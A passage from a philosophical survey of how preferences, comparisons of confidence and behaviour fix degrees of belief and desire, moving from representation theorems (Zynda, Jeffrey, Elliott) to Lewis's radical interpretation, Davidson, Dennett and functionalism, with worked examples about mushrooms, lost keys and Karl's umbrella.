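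The value of many things depends on the state of the world, even if it seems silly to suppose that hunger is worse in the presence of a death cap. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems can't correctly represent people whose values depend on the state in this way. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in rain, and any prize is worth twice as much to her when it rains. She will bet exactly like someone who has credence ⅔ in rain and whose utilities don't depend on the weather, so we couldn't tell from her bets that ⅔ is wrong.

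We could still rescale if we tried to restore state-independence by describing outcomes more fully, so that a prize on a wet day and a prize on a dry day counted as different outcomes. No outcome could then occur in both states, so we would have nothing whose value we could hold fixed while comparing wet days with dry ones. Her evidence about the weather might favour 0.5 over ⅔, but that is a further fact about her, beyond her preferences.

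### Zynda's rival beliefs

We can also keep the utilities and change the rule. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Lyle Zynda pointed out that preferences that fit probabilistic credences also fit "degrees of belief" that break the laws of probability. For example, we can multiply each credence by 9 and add 1, so that the new degrees run from 1, for certainty that something is false, to 10, for certainty that it is true. The mushroom finder then believes to degree 8.2 that her mushroom is a paddy straw and to degree 2.8 that it is a death cap. These add up to 11, but her degree of belief that it is one or the other is 10.

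The new rule of choice is to multiply the utility in each state by the degree of belief, subtract the utility once, and add up the results:

Eat: (8.2 × 1 − 1) + (2.8 × (−100) + 100) = −172.8

Don't eat: (8.2 × (−1) + 1) + (2.8 × (−1) + 1) = −9

Both totals are nine times the expected utilities, and the same is true of any other act, so the two rules always give her the same preferences.

For Meacham and Weisberg, representing someone as having probabilistic credences proves no more than representing a cash machine as a human bank teller who never gets tired. Zynda's response, as Meacham and Weisberg describe it, was to treat the rival representations as different notations for one state of mind, and to count as real only what they have in common. They agree that the mushroom finder thinks a paddy straw more likely than a death cap. They don't seem to agree that she thinks it four times as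 likely, since 8.2 is only about 2.9 times 2.8. On this view her real beliefs are comparisons, and the rest comes from our choice of numbers. (Zynda still has to assume state-independence, because when we swapped her credences even the comparison changed.)

Meacham and Weisberg object that if only comparisons are real, we could no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that one person is more confident of something than another person is. These differences seem to explain how people choose. You would decide at once whether to stake a prize on simple arithmetic or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. If your credences in two propositions are close enough, habit may decide which one you bet on, whereas a bigger gap would override the habit.

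A less drastic response is to deny that the rival numbers disagree about ratios. If 8.2 and 2.8 are just other names for credences of 0.8 and 0.2, we can recover the ratio by subtracting 1 from each number first: 7.2 is four times 1.8. Similarly, we have to convert temperatures from Celsius to kelvin before we ask whether one is twice another. *Realism and Representations* defends a view of this kind. Alan Hájek had objected that Zynda's numbers aren't probabilities, so they can't represent the credences of someone who obeys the laws of probability. The paper replies that credences are psychological states, not numbers, so Hájek's conclusion follows only if at most one set of numbers can represent them correctly. We could even represent each credence by 10 raised to the power of that credence, which gives about 6.3 and 1.6, and multiply these numbers where we would usually add probabilities.

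But *Realism and Representations* counts some descriptions that fit the same preferences as different psychologies, rather than changes of notation. These include the state-dependent descriptions and some that add an attitude to risk. For example, the mushroom finder might have credence 0.64 in the paddy straw, but give the better outcome of any gamble extra weight by using the square root of her credence in it, which is 0.8 for the paddy straw. Her preferences would be the same as before. Yet being less confident and more adventurous is surely a different state of mind from being more confident and neutral about risk. If that's right, preferences don't settle how strong her belief is unless we already know something about how she turns beliefs into preferences.

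### Good news and bad news

With Jeffrey's theory we don't have to change the rule or add anything to the utilities to find rival credences. Suppose a woman's parcel contains a book, a pen or a pair of socks. The following descriptions give different values to each piece of news about it, but they all give the same ranking:

| | Credence: book, pen, socks | Book | Book or pen | Pen | Book or socks | Pen or socks | Socks |
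|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Expects the book | 0.375, 0.5, 0.125 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Expects the socks | 0.125, 0.5, 0.375 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.67 |

She may think the book and the socks equally likely. Or she may think the book three times as likely and really hate socks, or think the socks three times as likely and really love books. Her preferences between these pieces of news are the same in all three cases.

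To construct such descriptions, set the value of learning nothing new to 0 and pick a number c. Then replace the credence and value of every proposition X by

Cr′(X) = Cr(X) · (1 + c · V(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + c · V(X)).

The table uses c = 0.5 and c = −0.5. As with the mushroom, credence times value stays the same. The values of propositions change, but their order doesn't, because V/(1 + cV) increases with V as long as 1 + cV is positive. This condition limits how large c can be in either direction. If there were no limit to how good or how bad news could be, 1 + cV would be negative somewhere for any c other than 0, so only one set of credences would fit the preferences. But it is strange to require someone's values to be unlimited in both directions before she can have definite beliefs about a parcel.

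### Why the theorems need so many options

Even if we insist on expected utility and state-independence, preferences settle a credence only if there are enough of them. The mushroom finder's table has two states and three outcomes (satisfied, hungry and dead). An act assigns one outcome to each state, so there are nine possible acts. Suppose we know how she ranks all nine and that her utilities are +1, −1 and −100. Any credence in the paddy straw between about 0.505 and 0.980 still gives the same ranking. To show that her credence is exactly 0.8, we would need a tie, for example some outcome worth −19.2 that she regards as just as good as eating the mushroom.

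Theorems guarantee enough ties, or close enough comparisons, by assuming very rich preferences. One of Savage's conditions is that if someone prefers one act to another, we can divide the possible states so finely that changing what happens in any one part, even to something wonderful or dreadful, doesn't reverse her preference. This condition can hold only if there are infinitely many states. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* notes that decision theorists usually treat it as a convenient simplification, not a requirement of rationality.

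In this paper, Edward Elliott therefore distinguishes between what expected utility theory requires and what a theorem about it requires. The theory requires that a person's preferences maximise expected utility for *at least one* set of probabilities and utilities, and the mushroom finder with nine acts easily satisfies this. A theorem adds conditions that guarantee *exactly one* set of probabilities. Someone who violates these extra conditions need not be irrational, and her credences may still be unique, because not all of the conditions are necessary for uniqueness.

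The requirement that she have a preference, or be indifferent, between any two options is also controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgements we make but doesn't oblige us to make them. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in asking only that a person's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that she could fill in the gaps without contradicting herself. But there may be many ways to fill them in, which can give her different credences. If credences depended on preferences alone, it's hard to see what would make one of these ways right.

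### Twice as confident

Before asking where the ratio between two credences comes from, we need to know what kind of numbers credences are. Elliott (2025), in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, uses the standard classification of scales:

| Scale | What the numbers tell us | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | which is greater | hotel stars, hardness of minerals |
| Interval | also how differences compare | temperature in Celsius, calendar years |
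| Ratio | also how many times greater | length, mass, duration |

The fact that 0.9 is three times 0.3 doesn't show that a credence of 0.9 is three times as strong as a credence of 0.3. Similarly, 90°F isn't three times as hot as 30°F, because the ratio depends on the scale. In Celsius, the same temperatures are about 32 and −1.

If we fix the rule of expected utility, though, there is a good argument that ratios of credences mean something. We can multiply all of someone's credences by 10, so that certainty is 10 instead of 1, and her acts will keep their order, so choosing 1 for certainty is like choosing metres over feet. When her preferences fit only one set of probabilities, multiplying all her credences by the same positive number is the only change that keeps that order, and it leaves every ratio as it was. But James Joyce has argued that if we reformulate the rule slightly, credences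 have only an interval scale.

Suppose the ratios do mean something. Comparativists think they rest on comparisons of confidence that don't mention preferences, such as being more confident of rain than of snow. For example, if I am certain that exactly one of four tickets will win, and equally confident in each, then I am a quarter as confident that any given ticket will win as I am that one of the four will. We measure lengths in much the same way, by dividing a rod into equal parts.

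Sometimes this works even when we can't divide the whole into equal parts. Suppose there are four possibilities. The last three seem equally likely, and the first seems as likely as any two of them together. Then the first has probability 2/5 and the others 1/5 each. In 1976 Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti worked out in general when comparisons of confidence determine a unique set of probabilities. They imagined making copies of events and combining them, as we might lay copies of a rod end to end. Here, five copies of the first possibility would be as big as two copies of the whole. Comparisons fix the probabilities if there is only one consistent way to extend them to all such combinations.

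### The lost keys

Often there is more than one way. If the mushroom finder thinks only about the two kinds of mushroom, her comparisons tell us that she finds a paddy straw more likely, which fits any credence above 0.5. Elliott has a less obvious example with three possibilities, which we can turn into a story about lost keys. Someone is sure that her keys are in her coat, her bag or her car. She is as confident that they are in the coat as that they are in one of the other places, and more confident of the bag than of the car. All of these probabilities fit:

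| | Coat | Bag | Car | Bag compared with car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixths | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | twice as likely |
| Eighths | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | three times as likely |
| Tenths | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | four times as likely |

Comparativists, among them H. Orri Stefánsson in 2018, have tried to show that comparisons of confidence can yield ratios between degrees of belief. One natural way is to bring in more propositions. Suppose someone is exactly as confident that her keys are in the bag as that one of the first three tickets will win a fair lottery with eight tickets. Her credence that the keys are in the bag is then 3/8. Savage's conditions guarantee that such comparisons are available, so, as Elliott points out, comparisons of confidence could explain the ratios by themselves whenever Savage's theorem applies. But someone can surely be more confident that her keys are in the bag than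 that they are in the car without having precise opinions about lotteries. The comparativist needs to say what the ratio between her degrees of belief is in that case.

We could also add conditional comparisons, such as whether she is more confident that the keys are in the bag or that, if they aren't in the coat, they are in the car. With sixths, both probabilities are 1/3. With eighths, they are 3/8 and 1/4, so this comparison distinguishes sixths from eighths. But eighths and tenths give the same result for every conditional comparison.

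Elliott argues generally that adding more kinds of comparison won't be enough. With three possibilities there are only eight events, including the impossible one and the certain one, so any finite list of relations between events can hold in only finitely many patterns. Each pattern can single out at most one set of probabilities, so the relations can single out only finitely many sets. But the table above continues forever, with twelfths, fourteenths and so on, and with enough outcomes to choose between, preferences could single out any row. The argument is convincing if we keep to three possibilities, but it doesn't rule out the lottery, which adds new possibilities.

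### Combining preferences and comparisons

Elliott proposes that ratios of confidence depend, at least sometimes, on how confidence and preference interact. To show that this is possible, he proves a theorem that starts with preferences between acts and comparisons of confidence between events, without defining either in terms of the other. Joyce proved a theorem of this sort in 1999, but his conditions on the comparisons were strong enough to fix the probabilities without using preferences. Elliott puts almost no conditions on the comparisons, to avoid building the ratios into them.

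He assumes that there are finitely many states and outcomes, and that the agent can rank all the acts. He links her preferences to her confidence by assuming that she would rather bet on one event than on another, for the same prizes, just when she is more confident of it. She must consider some event as likely as not, which works like Ramsey's N and ensures that the steps from each outcome to the next best are equal in utility. Improving an outcome in any state she takes seriously must improve the act. There must also be enough outcomes to compare each state with the least likely one, whose probability must divide evenly into the probabilities of all the others.

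Given these conditions, only one set of probabilities fits her preferences under the rule of expected utility, and it also agrees with her comparisons of confidence. Her utilities are also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof uses what Elliott calls exchange rates. Suppose the woman who lost her keys is indifferent between getting one unit of utility if they are in the bag and getting three units if they are in the car. Then she must think the bag is three times as likely, so the row with eighths is correct. If two units for the car were enough to make her indifferent, the row with sixths would be correct. Five outcomes, with utilities from 0 to 4, are enough to tell these rows apart. They allow 125 acts, and Elliott lists the full ranking of them for each row.

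Preferences here supply the ratios that the comparisons lack, but Elliott isn't claiming that credences are nothing but preferences. He compares confidence to density. We can explain what makes one rod twice as long as another by laying two copies of the shorter one end to end, but putting two identical lumps of iron together doesn't double their density. To explain what "twice as dense" means, we have to mention mass and volume, and it doesn't follow that density is less real than they are.

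The theorem still assumes state-independence. If the woman cares more about what happens when her keys are in the car, the exchange rate of three to one no longer gives the ratio of her credences. Comparisons of confidence would help a little. The mushroom finder is more confident of a paddy straw than of a death cap, which would rule out the description on which she is 80% confident of a death cap. It wouldn't rule out credences of 8/9 in a paddy straw and 1/9 in a death cap.

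Comparisons of confidence help Jeffrey's theory more. If the woman with the parcel is equally confident of the book and the socks, only the first row of that table can be right. But being more confident of one thing than another is already an attitude with content, so even where these theorems succeed, they explain how strong a belief is by starting from states that are about books and socks.

### Credences without exact numbers

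Perhaps we shouldn't expect an exact ratio between every two degrees of belief. Elliott, in *How to Read a Representor*, asks us to imagine an old pack of cards with some missing, though we don't know how many or which. Most people have some confidence that the next card will be a heart, and some confidence that there will be more than 12 billion people in 2100, but they can't say that one is, for example, 1.37 times the other. This doesn't seem to be just a failure of introspection. There may be nothing about us that would make such a precise claim true.

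A common way to model this is with a set of probability functions, which philosophers call a representor. Suppose the functions in the mushroom finder's set assign probabilities from 0.7 to 0.9 to the mushroom being a paddy straw. Then leaving it is better on every function. If the probabilities range from 0.97 to 0.99, eating it is better on some functions but not on others. We lose information if we record only the range. In each of two sets, the probabilities of rain and of wind might both range from 0.4 to 0.6, but every function in the first set might make rain and wind equally likely, while most functions in the second don't.

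We can't always attribute to the agent whatever is true of every function in the set. If every function gives hearts a higher probability than a crowded planet, this rule implies that she is more confident of hearts. But every function also makes hearts some exact number of times as likely as a crowded planet, so the rule also implies that there is an exact ratio between her degrees of confidence, which we wanted to deny. We therefore need a way to tell which features of the set describe the agent and which come from building the model out of precise functions.

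One interpretation treats the set as representing vagueness. It may be vague where a cat ends and the air begins, but every precise boundary we might draw would enclose something very like the cat. Similarly, each function in the set is one way of making the agent's beliefs precise. Elliott finds this plausible when the functions are close together, since someone could easily be in a state that resembles both a credence of 0.339 and a credence of 0.341. But philosophers also use sets whose credences range from 0 to 1, and nobody behaves almost as if she were certain that a claim is true and also almost as if she were certain that it is false.

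Comparativists instead take the set to represent only the comparisons of confidence that its members share. This avoids the problem with wide ranges but brings back the problem with the lost keys. The functions with sixths, eighths and tenths agree on every comparison, so on this reading a set containing all three describes the same beliefs as a set containing only one of them. That seems wrong if the woman's exchange rates are precise in one case and not in the other.

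Elliott prefers to interpret these sets by the role they play in theories of choice and learning. If those theories imply the same things about an agent whichever of two sets we use, we needn't suppose that the difference between the sets corresponds to anything in her beliefs.

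## Could having beliefs and desires consist in acting sensibly given them?

Ramsey and his successors start from preferences, but a preference is already about something. An explanation of intentionality has to start from non-mental facts. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) first set the task of using such facts to work out what a person, Karl, believes, desires and means.

Lewis supposes that we know Karl thoroughly, but only as a physical system. We know how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs and gives off, the mass and charge of every particle in him, and his whole physical history. We also know what causes what in him, and what would have happened in other circumstances. No real investigator could have so much information, but Lewis is asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes what he does, not how anyone could find out. He presupposes that they do make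 it true, so two physically identical Karls couldn't differ in what they believed or wanted.

*Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998) discusses the familiar definition that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true, in ways that maximise the expected satisfaction of one's desires. Like Braithwaite's, this definition mentions desires, so it can't explain a single belief on its own. Lewis responds by solving for all of Karl's beliefs and desires together, as we solve simultaneous equations.

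### Rationalisation and Charity

The equations come from what Lewis calls our common-sense theory of persons, which is what everyone takes for granted about how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. The theory implicitly defines its terms, as Newton's laws define mass and force. Something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires if and only if it more or less conforms to the theory. The claim that human beings have such systems is then empirical, but it is so well confirmed that we hardly notice making it.

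Lewis wants only common sense in the theory, because a definition of belief that relied on some discovery about the brain would define something other than belief. He thinks decision theory qualifies, though it may not seem to, because its core is a systematic statement of platitudes about belief, desire and choice.

He lists six principles. Four concern language, for example the principle that speakers generally try to utter only true sentences. The other two, Rationalisation and Charity, concern beliefs and desires directly.

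According to the principle of Rationalisation, we should represent Karl as a rational agent, whose beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's formulation, what Karl does at a given time should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it, among all the mutually exclusive things he might do then, by the credences and utilities we assign to him. "What he does" here means bodily movement, such as his fingers following a certain path, which is a physical fact. We can't describe the movement as signing a cheque for this purpose, because whether he is doing that depends on what he intends.

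According to the principle of Charity, we should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. We have to judge this by our own opinions, since the alternative, as Lewis points out, is to go by opinions we don't hold. A crude version of the principle would give Karl our beliefs and desires wherever possible, but if people have lied to him all his life, it is more charitable to attribute to him the errors we would have made in his place. Lewis therefore suggests that one method of learning should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and roughly to Karl's given his. Similarly, one set of basic values should lead roughly to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's given his. The match is only rough because upbringing also changes people, so Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

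If Karl takes an umbrella when he sees dark clouds, Rationalisation allows that he expects rain and hates getting wet. It also allows that he expects a shower of meteorites and thinks an umbrella will stop them. Charity favours the first interpretation, unless Karl has had some very unusual evidence.

### Fitting every course of evidence

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis gives a fuller condition that connects evidence and behaviour. It starts with the credences and utilities an agent has before receiving any evidence. The credence function P assigns a probability to every possible world, where a world is a complete way things could be, and the utility function U assigns each world a number for how much the agent wants it.

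The agent learns by conditionalisation. This means that when her total evidence is e, her credence in any proposition h becomes

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e).

In other words, she drops the worlds that her evidence rules out and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. Her basic utilities stay the same. We can now state the condition:

A probability function P and a utility function U fit an agent if and only if every course of evidence e would put her into a state that causes behaviour with the greatest expected utility according to P(· | e) and U.

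A course of evidence is everything the agent might learn through her senses up to some time. The condition covers every such course, including those that never happen.

Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* corrects the common idea that this account depends on a representation theorem. Karl's preferences needn't determine a unique P and U, because Lewis has further principles for choosing among the pairs that fit them.

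The condition is still a great simplification, and Lewis himself calls his simplifications "dire". Among other things, he leaves out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of people's logical ability. He mentions other requirements of fit. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. Round things should typically cause the experience of seeing something round, and that experience should typically cause the belief that something round is there.

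### Karl's umbrella

A small example shows how the condition works. Before Karl looks out of the window, his credences are as follows:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Clear sky | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he sees clouds, his credence in rain becomes 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. If he sees a clear sky, it becomes 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Carrying an umbrella lowers his utility by 1 unit, and getting wet lowers it by 5. An umbrella always keeps him dry.

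| | Expected utility of carrying it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds | −1 | 0.7 × (−5) = −3.5 |
| Clear sky | −1 | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 |

So he should carry it when the sky is cloudy and leave it at home when it's clear. In general, he should carry it when 5 times his credence in rain is more than 1, that is, when his credence is above 0.2.

Now suppose we know only what Karl is disposed to do: he carries an umbrella under clouds and not under a clear sky. The numbers above fit this, but so do countless others. To narrow them down, we can give him heavier and heavier umbrellas. Suppose we already have a number for how much he minds carrying each one. Under clouds, he stops carrying them when that number reaches 3.5.

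This gives us the product of Karl's credence in rain and how much he minds getting wet. It might be 0.7 × 5, or it might be 0.5 × 7, in which case he is less sure of rain and minds getting wet more. We still can't tell which is right if we repeat the experiment under a clear sky. He stops there at 0.5, which might be 0.1 × 5 or 1/14 × 7. But if he minds getting wet equally in both cases, we do learn that he is seven times as confident of rain under clouds as under a clear sky.

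We need other kinds of choice. For example, we could let Karl choose between a bar of chocolate if it rains and the same bar if it stays dry. When it is cloudy, he will choose the first if his credence in rain is 0.7, but he will be indifferent if it is 0.5. Or we could wait for a downpour. If Karl is then certain of getting wet without his umbrella, he will stop carrying it when the cost reaches 5 on one interpretation and 7 on the other.

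The first test assumes that Karl likes chocolate equally in all weathers, and the second assumes that he is certain it is raining when he is standing in the rain. If his credence in rain were only 5/7, the interpretation on which getting wet has a disutility of 7 would also fit what he does in the downpour, because 5/7 × 7 is 5. It would be absurd to think that Karl doubts it is raining while he is getting wet, but that judgement relies on our view of what his evidence supports, and so on Charity.

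### What Karl would have done

Suppose Karl lives in a place where it has been cloudy every day of his life, so he has always carried his umbrella. A dandy in the same town has also always carried one, because he thinks it completes his outfit. Carrying it has a utility of +1 for him. The two men have had the same evidence and behaved alike, but under a clear sky, Karl would leave his umbrella at home and the dandy would take his. Part of what makes their desires different is how they would behave in weather neither has seen.

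Elliott gives the example of Karl, who is afraid of clowns. Part of having this fear, for Karl, is that he would run away if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. He can have the fear even if he never sees a clown.

Taken literally, the two principles from 1974 leave this out. We use Charity to compare Karl's beliefs with the evidence he has actually had, and Rationalisation to compare his beliefs and desires with what he actually does. Some philosophers, such as Anandi Hattiangadi, therefore describe Lewis's view as a vote, in which each principle ranks interpretations separately and the correct interpretation is the best compromise. Elliott objects that such a compromise can't depend on something that is irrelevant to every ranking.

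The condition from 1983 doesn't have this problem. Karl's state under clouds and the state he would have been in under a clear sky both have to come from the same P and U, so what he would have done under a clear sky constrains what he believes and wants now. Elliott adds that we have to interpret his state after any evidence as the result of updating his earlier state. Otherwise we could explain everything he does by beliefs unrelated to those he had a minute before.

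What a person would do later also matters to what they believe now. Suppose two people both have credence 0.7 in rain and are carrying umbrellas. If they heard a forecast of dry weather, one would put the umbrella away, and the other, who thinks forecasts are worthless, would keep it. They already have different beliefs about forecasts, even if they hear no forecast and behave the same way.

We should distinguish what Karl would do with different evidence from what he would do with different options. On one common view, Karl prefers one thing to another if he would choose it when only those two were available. In Elliott's counterexample, Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his own lane. He would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather keep going, and let the other cyclist go round him, than stop. If he can't change lanes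 but doesn't know this, he will try to anyway. If he finds out, he may conclude that the other cyclist can't change lanes either, and then he will stop. So what he would choose if he had only two options doesn't show which of them he actually prefers.

On Lewis's view, by contrast, when Karl learns that he can't change lanes, he just gains more evidence, and stopping makes sense given that evidence. We should be equally careful with the umbrellas, because if someone kept handing Karl heavier ones, he might wonder whether they knew something about the weather.

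### Davidson's interpreter and Dennett's predictions

If certain credences and utilities fit Karl, is that all there is to his having them? The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett both gave answers close to yes.

Davidson's radical interpreter tries to understand a speaker of an unknown language. She notices, for example, that the speaker accepts the sentence "es regnet" when it is raining. She works out his beliefs and the meanings of his words together, by assuming that he is largely consistent and right about things. In a passage that Byrne quotes in *Interpretivism*, Davidson claims that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn". On this view, the principles of interpretation are constitutive, which means that they are part of what it is to have a belief and not just good advice for interpreters.

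As Byrne states the general idea, someone believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute that belief to her. This would explain why physically identical people in identical surroundings have the same beliefs, since the interpreter would have no reason to treat them differently. But the interpreter has beliefs too, so the view would explain belief in terms of belief. Byrne concludes that the view isn't about what makes it true that someone has a belief. If so, it doesn't solve the problem of intentionality, even if it is correct.

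Davidson also starts with the sentences that a speaker accepts as true, and accepting a sentence is already a mental state. Lewis complains that this gives too much weight to language and too little to what people do without speaking. Karl can show that he expects rain, for example, without saying so. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of his behaviour, treating speech like any other kind, and only then what his words mean.

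In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can take the physical stance and calculate the effects of its circuits and currents. We can take the design stance and follow its program, assuming that nothing breaks. Or we can take the intentional stance, treating the computer as having information and goals and asking what the most sensible move would be. For a good chess computer, only the intentional stance is practical.

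We do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go, without having studied mice in mazes. Dennett thinks we could even do it with creatures on a distant planet that were nothing like us. If they had evolved by natural selection, we could expect them to respond sensibly to the dangers and opportunities around them.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that our calculation would be the same whatever we called the states we attributed to the computer, not that it really had beliefs. In a 1979 paper that Byrne quotes, he went further and said that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way. The system has whatever beliefs we attribute to it under the most predictive interpretation.

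This account has the advantage of covering mice, machines and Martians without any theory of what is inside them, but it leaves unclear whose predictions count. In 1971 Dennett held that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how an observer predicts its behaviour. That is reasonable for a way of explaining behaviour, but whether Karl expects rain shouldn't depend on who is watching him or how much physics they know. So "predictable" would have to mean predictable in principle, by anyone who tried.

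### Causes inside the agent

Lewis denies that someone has beliefs and desires just because we can predict their behaviour by attributing them. In *Reduction of Mind*, he says that a behaviourist interprets the person, whereas he interprets an inner state of the person. On his view, Karl's beliefs and desires are a state inside him that perception changes and that typically causes his behaviour. Its contents are those that best make sense of the behaviour it tends to cause. If Karl had no such state, he wouldn't expect rain, however well we could predict his behaviour by pretending that he did.

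This is functionalism, and it comes with a method for escaping from Chisholm's circle. We write down what common sense tells us about beliefs, desires and intentions, and then replace each mental word with a variable. For the umbrella, a very crude version would be:

There are states x, y and z such that dark clouds typically cause x, x and y together typically cause z, and z typically causes the person to pick up an umbrella.

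Expecting rain is being in whatever state takes the place of x, wanting to stay dry is being in whatever state takes the place of y, and intending to take an umbrella is being in whatever state takes the place of z. This defines all three at once without using any mental words.

A serious version would be far longer and would need to include degrees of belief and desire. Probably no states would fit it perfectly. Elliott explains that the mental words then refer to whichever states come closest, if they come close enough. Lewis also preferred to treat someone's whole system of beliefs and desires as one state. There may be no separate piece of Karl's brain that is his belief about rain, just as there may be no separate piece of a map that records how far Paris is from Rome.

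The word "typically" in the definition raises the question of whom the states have to be typical of. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. If one calculator is defective and the state doesn't have its usual effects, we would still say that the number is in the register.

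People might be like this too. If Karl is in the state that normally plays the role of the belief that one is a fool in human beings, he might have that belief even though the state doesn't play that role in him. A functionalist can also say that someone who is completely paralysed expects rain and would like an umbrella. His states have no effect on what he does, but in most people they would.

This view makes Karl's beliefs depend partly on other people, when we would expect them to depend only on Karl. Lewis shares some of this intuition, but he also thinks that mental states must sometimes be able to fail to play their usual roles. His compromise is that Karl's beliefs are states of Karl, but facts about other people help determine which beliefs they are. A state can then fail to play its usual role, as long as such failures are exceptional.

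It may also be unclear which kind Karl belongs to. If human brains differ too much, Lewis allows that the relevant kind might contain only Karl, as he is and as he might have been. Then comparing him with other people wouldn't help. This seems more likely to be a problem for a belief about rain than for pain, because people acquire beliefs in such different ways that the same belief may well involve different connections in different brains. If several choices of kind are equally good and give Karl different beliefs, Lewis accepts that, to that extent, there is no fact about which of those beliefs Karl has.

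### Was Lewis an interpretivist?

Many philosophers have nevertheless taken Lewis to mean that having certain beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in certain ways in response to certain evidence. Elliott calls this a myth, but thinks Lewis's 1974 paper is partly to blame. Near its end, Lewis proposes to work out all of Karl's attitudes from his behaviour and his history of evidence, with only Rationalisation and Charity as guides. He says nothing there about inner causes or about other people like Karl.

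Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis's paper began as a response to Davidson. Lewis later warned readers about this and admitted he had granted Davidson too much. In a letter that Elliott quotes, he called the paper "too behaviouristic". According to Elliott, the talk of interpreting Karl is only a vivid way of describing our common-sense understanding of the typical causes and effects of beliefs and desires. Byrne also denies that Lewis is an interpretivist, because Lewis's account would work just as well without an interpreter.

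Elliott is right that Lewis believed in inner causes and compared Karl with others of his kind. But reading Lewis as an interpretivist isn't entirely a mistake. In the postscript where he discusses the calculator, Lewis says that to believe you are a fool is to be such that the best scheme of interpretation for your kind assigns you that belief. So if interpretivism is the view that agents have the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation assigns them, Lewis accepts a version of it, though one about inner states and about kinds of creature rather than individuals. Elliott would probably not object, since he grants that Lewis is an interpretivist in some senses of the word.

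### Contents as labels

If Karl's belief is an inner state with certain causes and effects, we can ask what its content has to do with them. It is natural to say that Karl picks up his umbrella because his belief is about rain. But many philosophers think of a belief as a relation to a proposition, which is an abstract object like a number. *Numbers and Propositions* raises the difficulty that abstract objects don't cause anything, so it is hard to see how a belief's effects could depend on one.

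Lewis reverses the order of explanation. The state has its causes and effects first, and we then give it a content as a label that records them. He likens this to labelling temperatures with numbers, a comparison Elliott traces to a letter Lewis wrote in 1977. We give hotter things higher numbers, which lets us use arithmetic to reason about heat, but a cup of tea at 60°C doesn't contain or represent the number 60.

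Beckermann (2012), in *Aufsätze*, develops the same idea with mass. In "This cube has a mass of 2 kg", the number word just helps us pick out one property from a large family. The sentence seems to relate the cube to the number 2, but we could describe the same property with different numbers, as a mass of 2,000 grams or about 70.55 ounces. Beckermann thinks the words "that dogs bark" work similarly when we say that someone believes that dogs bark. They pick out a state, and we needn't suppose that the state also has a mysterious property of containing a meaning.

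Numbers are good labels for masses because relations between the numbers match relations between the objects. If three objects have masses of 2, 4 and 6 kg, the first two together will balance the third, and the second needs twice as much force as the first to accelerate at the same rate. One might hope that beliefs match propositions just as neatly, with one belief causing another exactly when the first belief's proposition logically implies the second's.

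Beckermann shows that this proposal doesn't work. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, and people form beliefs for good reasons that fall short of proof. The proposal also leaves out how beliefs depend on a person's surroundings and affect what she does. It doesn't distinguish beliefs from desires or determine their contents. If we swap the German chancellor Konrad Adenauer with the tenor Luciano Pavarotti in all of someone's beliefs, and "is chancellor" with "is a tenor", all the logical relations between the beliefs stay the same.

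Beckermann responds that labels only have to be useful, so they can be justified without a perfect match. We could have called the colours "colour 1", "colour 2" and so on, but we don't because we would gain nothing by it.

Lewis's condition of fit shows what we gain from labelling states with contents and degrees. The label for Karl's whole system of beliefs and desires is a pair of functions, P and U. We can use it to calculate what he will do whether the sky is cloudy or clear, whatever his umbrella weighs and whatever the forecast. The scheme includes surroundings and behaviour from the beginning, and beliefs differ from desires because evidence changes P but not U. The label needs strengths as well as contents, because if we knew only that Karl had some confidence in rain and some dislike of getting wet, we couldn't predict when he would leave his umbrella at home.

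These labels need not match the way we ordinarily talk about beliefs. In one of Elliott's examples, Karl sees Bernard sneaking through the shadows but can't make out who it is. To predict what Karl will do, we should say he believes that the person in front of him is sneaking about. If we said he believed this of Bernard, we might expect him to call out Bernard's name. But in ordinary conversation we might well say "Karl believes that Bernard is sneaking about", because Bernard is the person he is looking at. Lewis thinks that many ordinary reports of belief are mixed in this way, partly about what is in someone's head and partly about what is around them.

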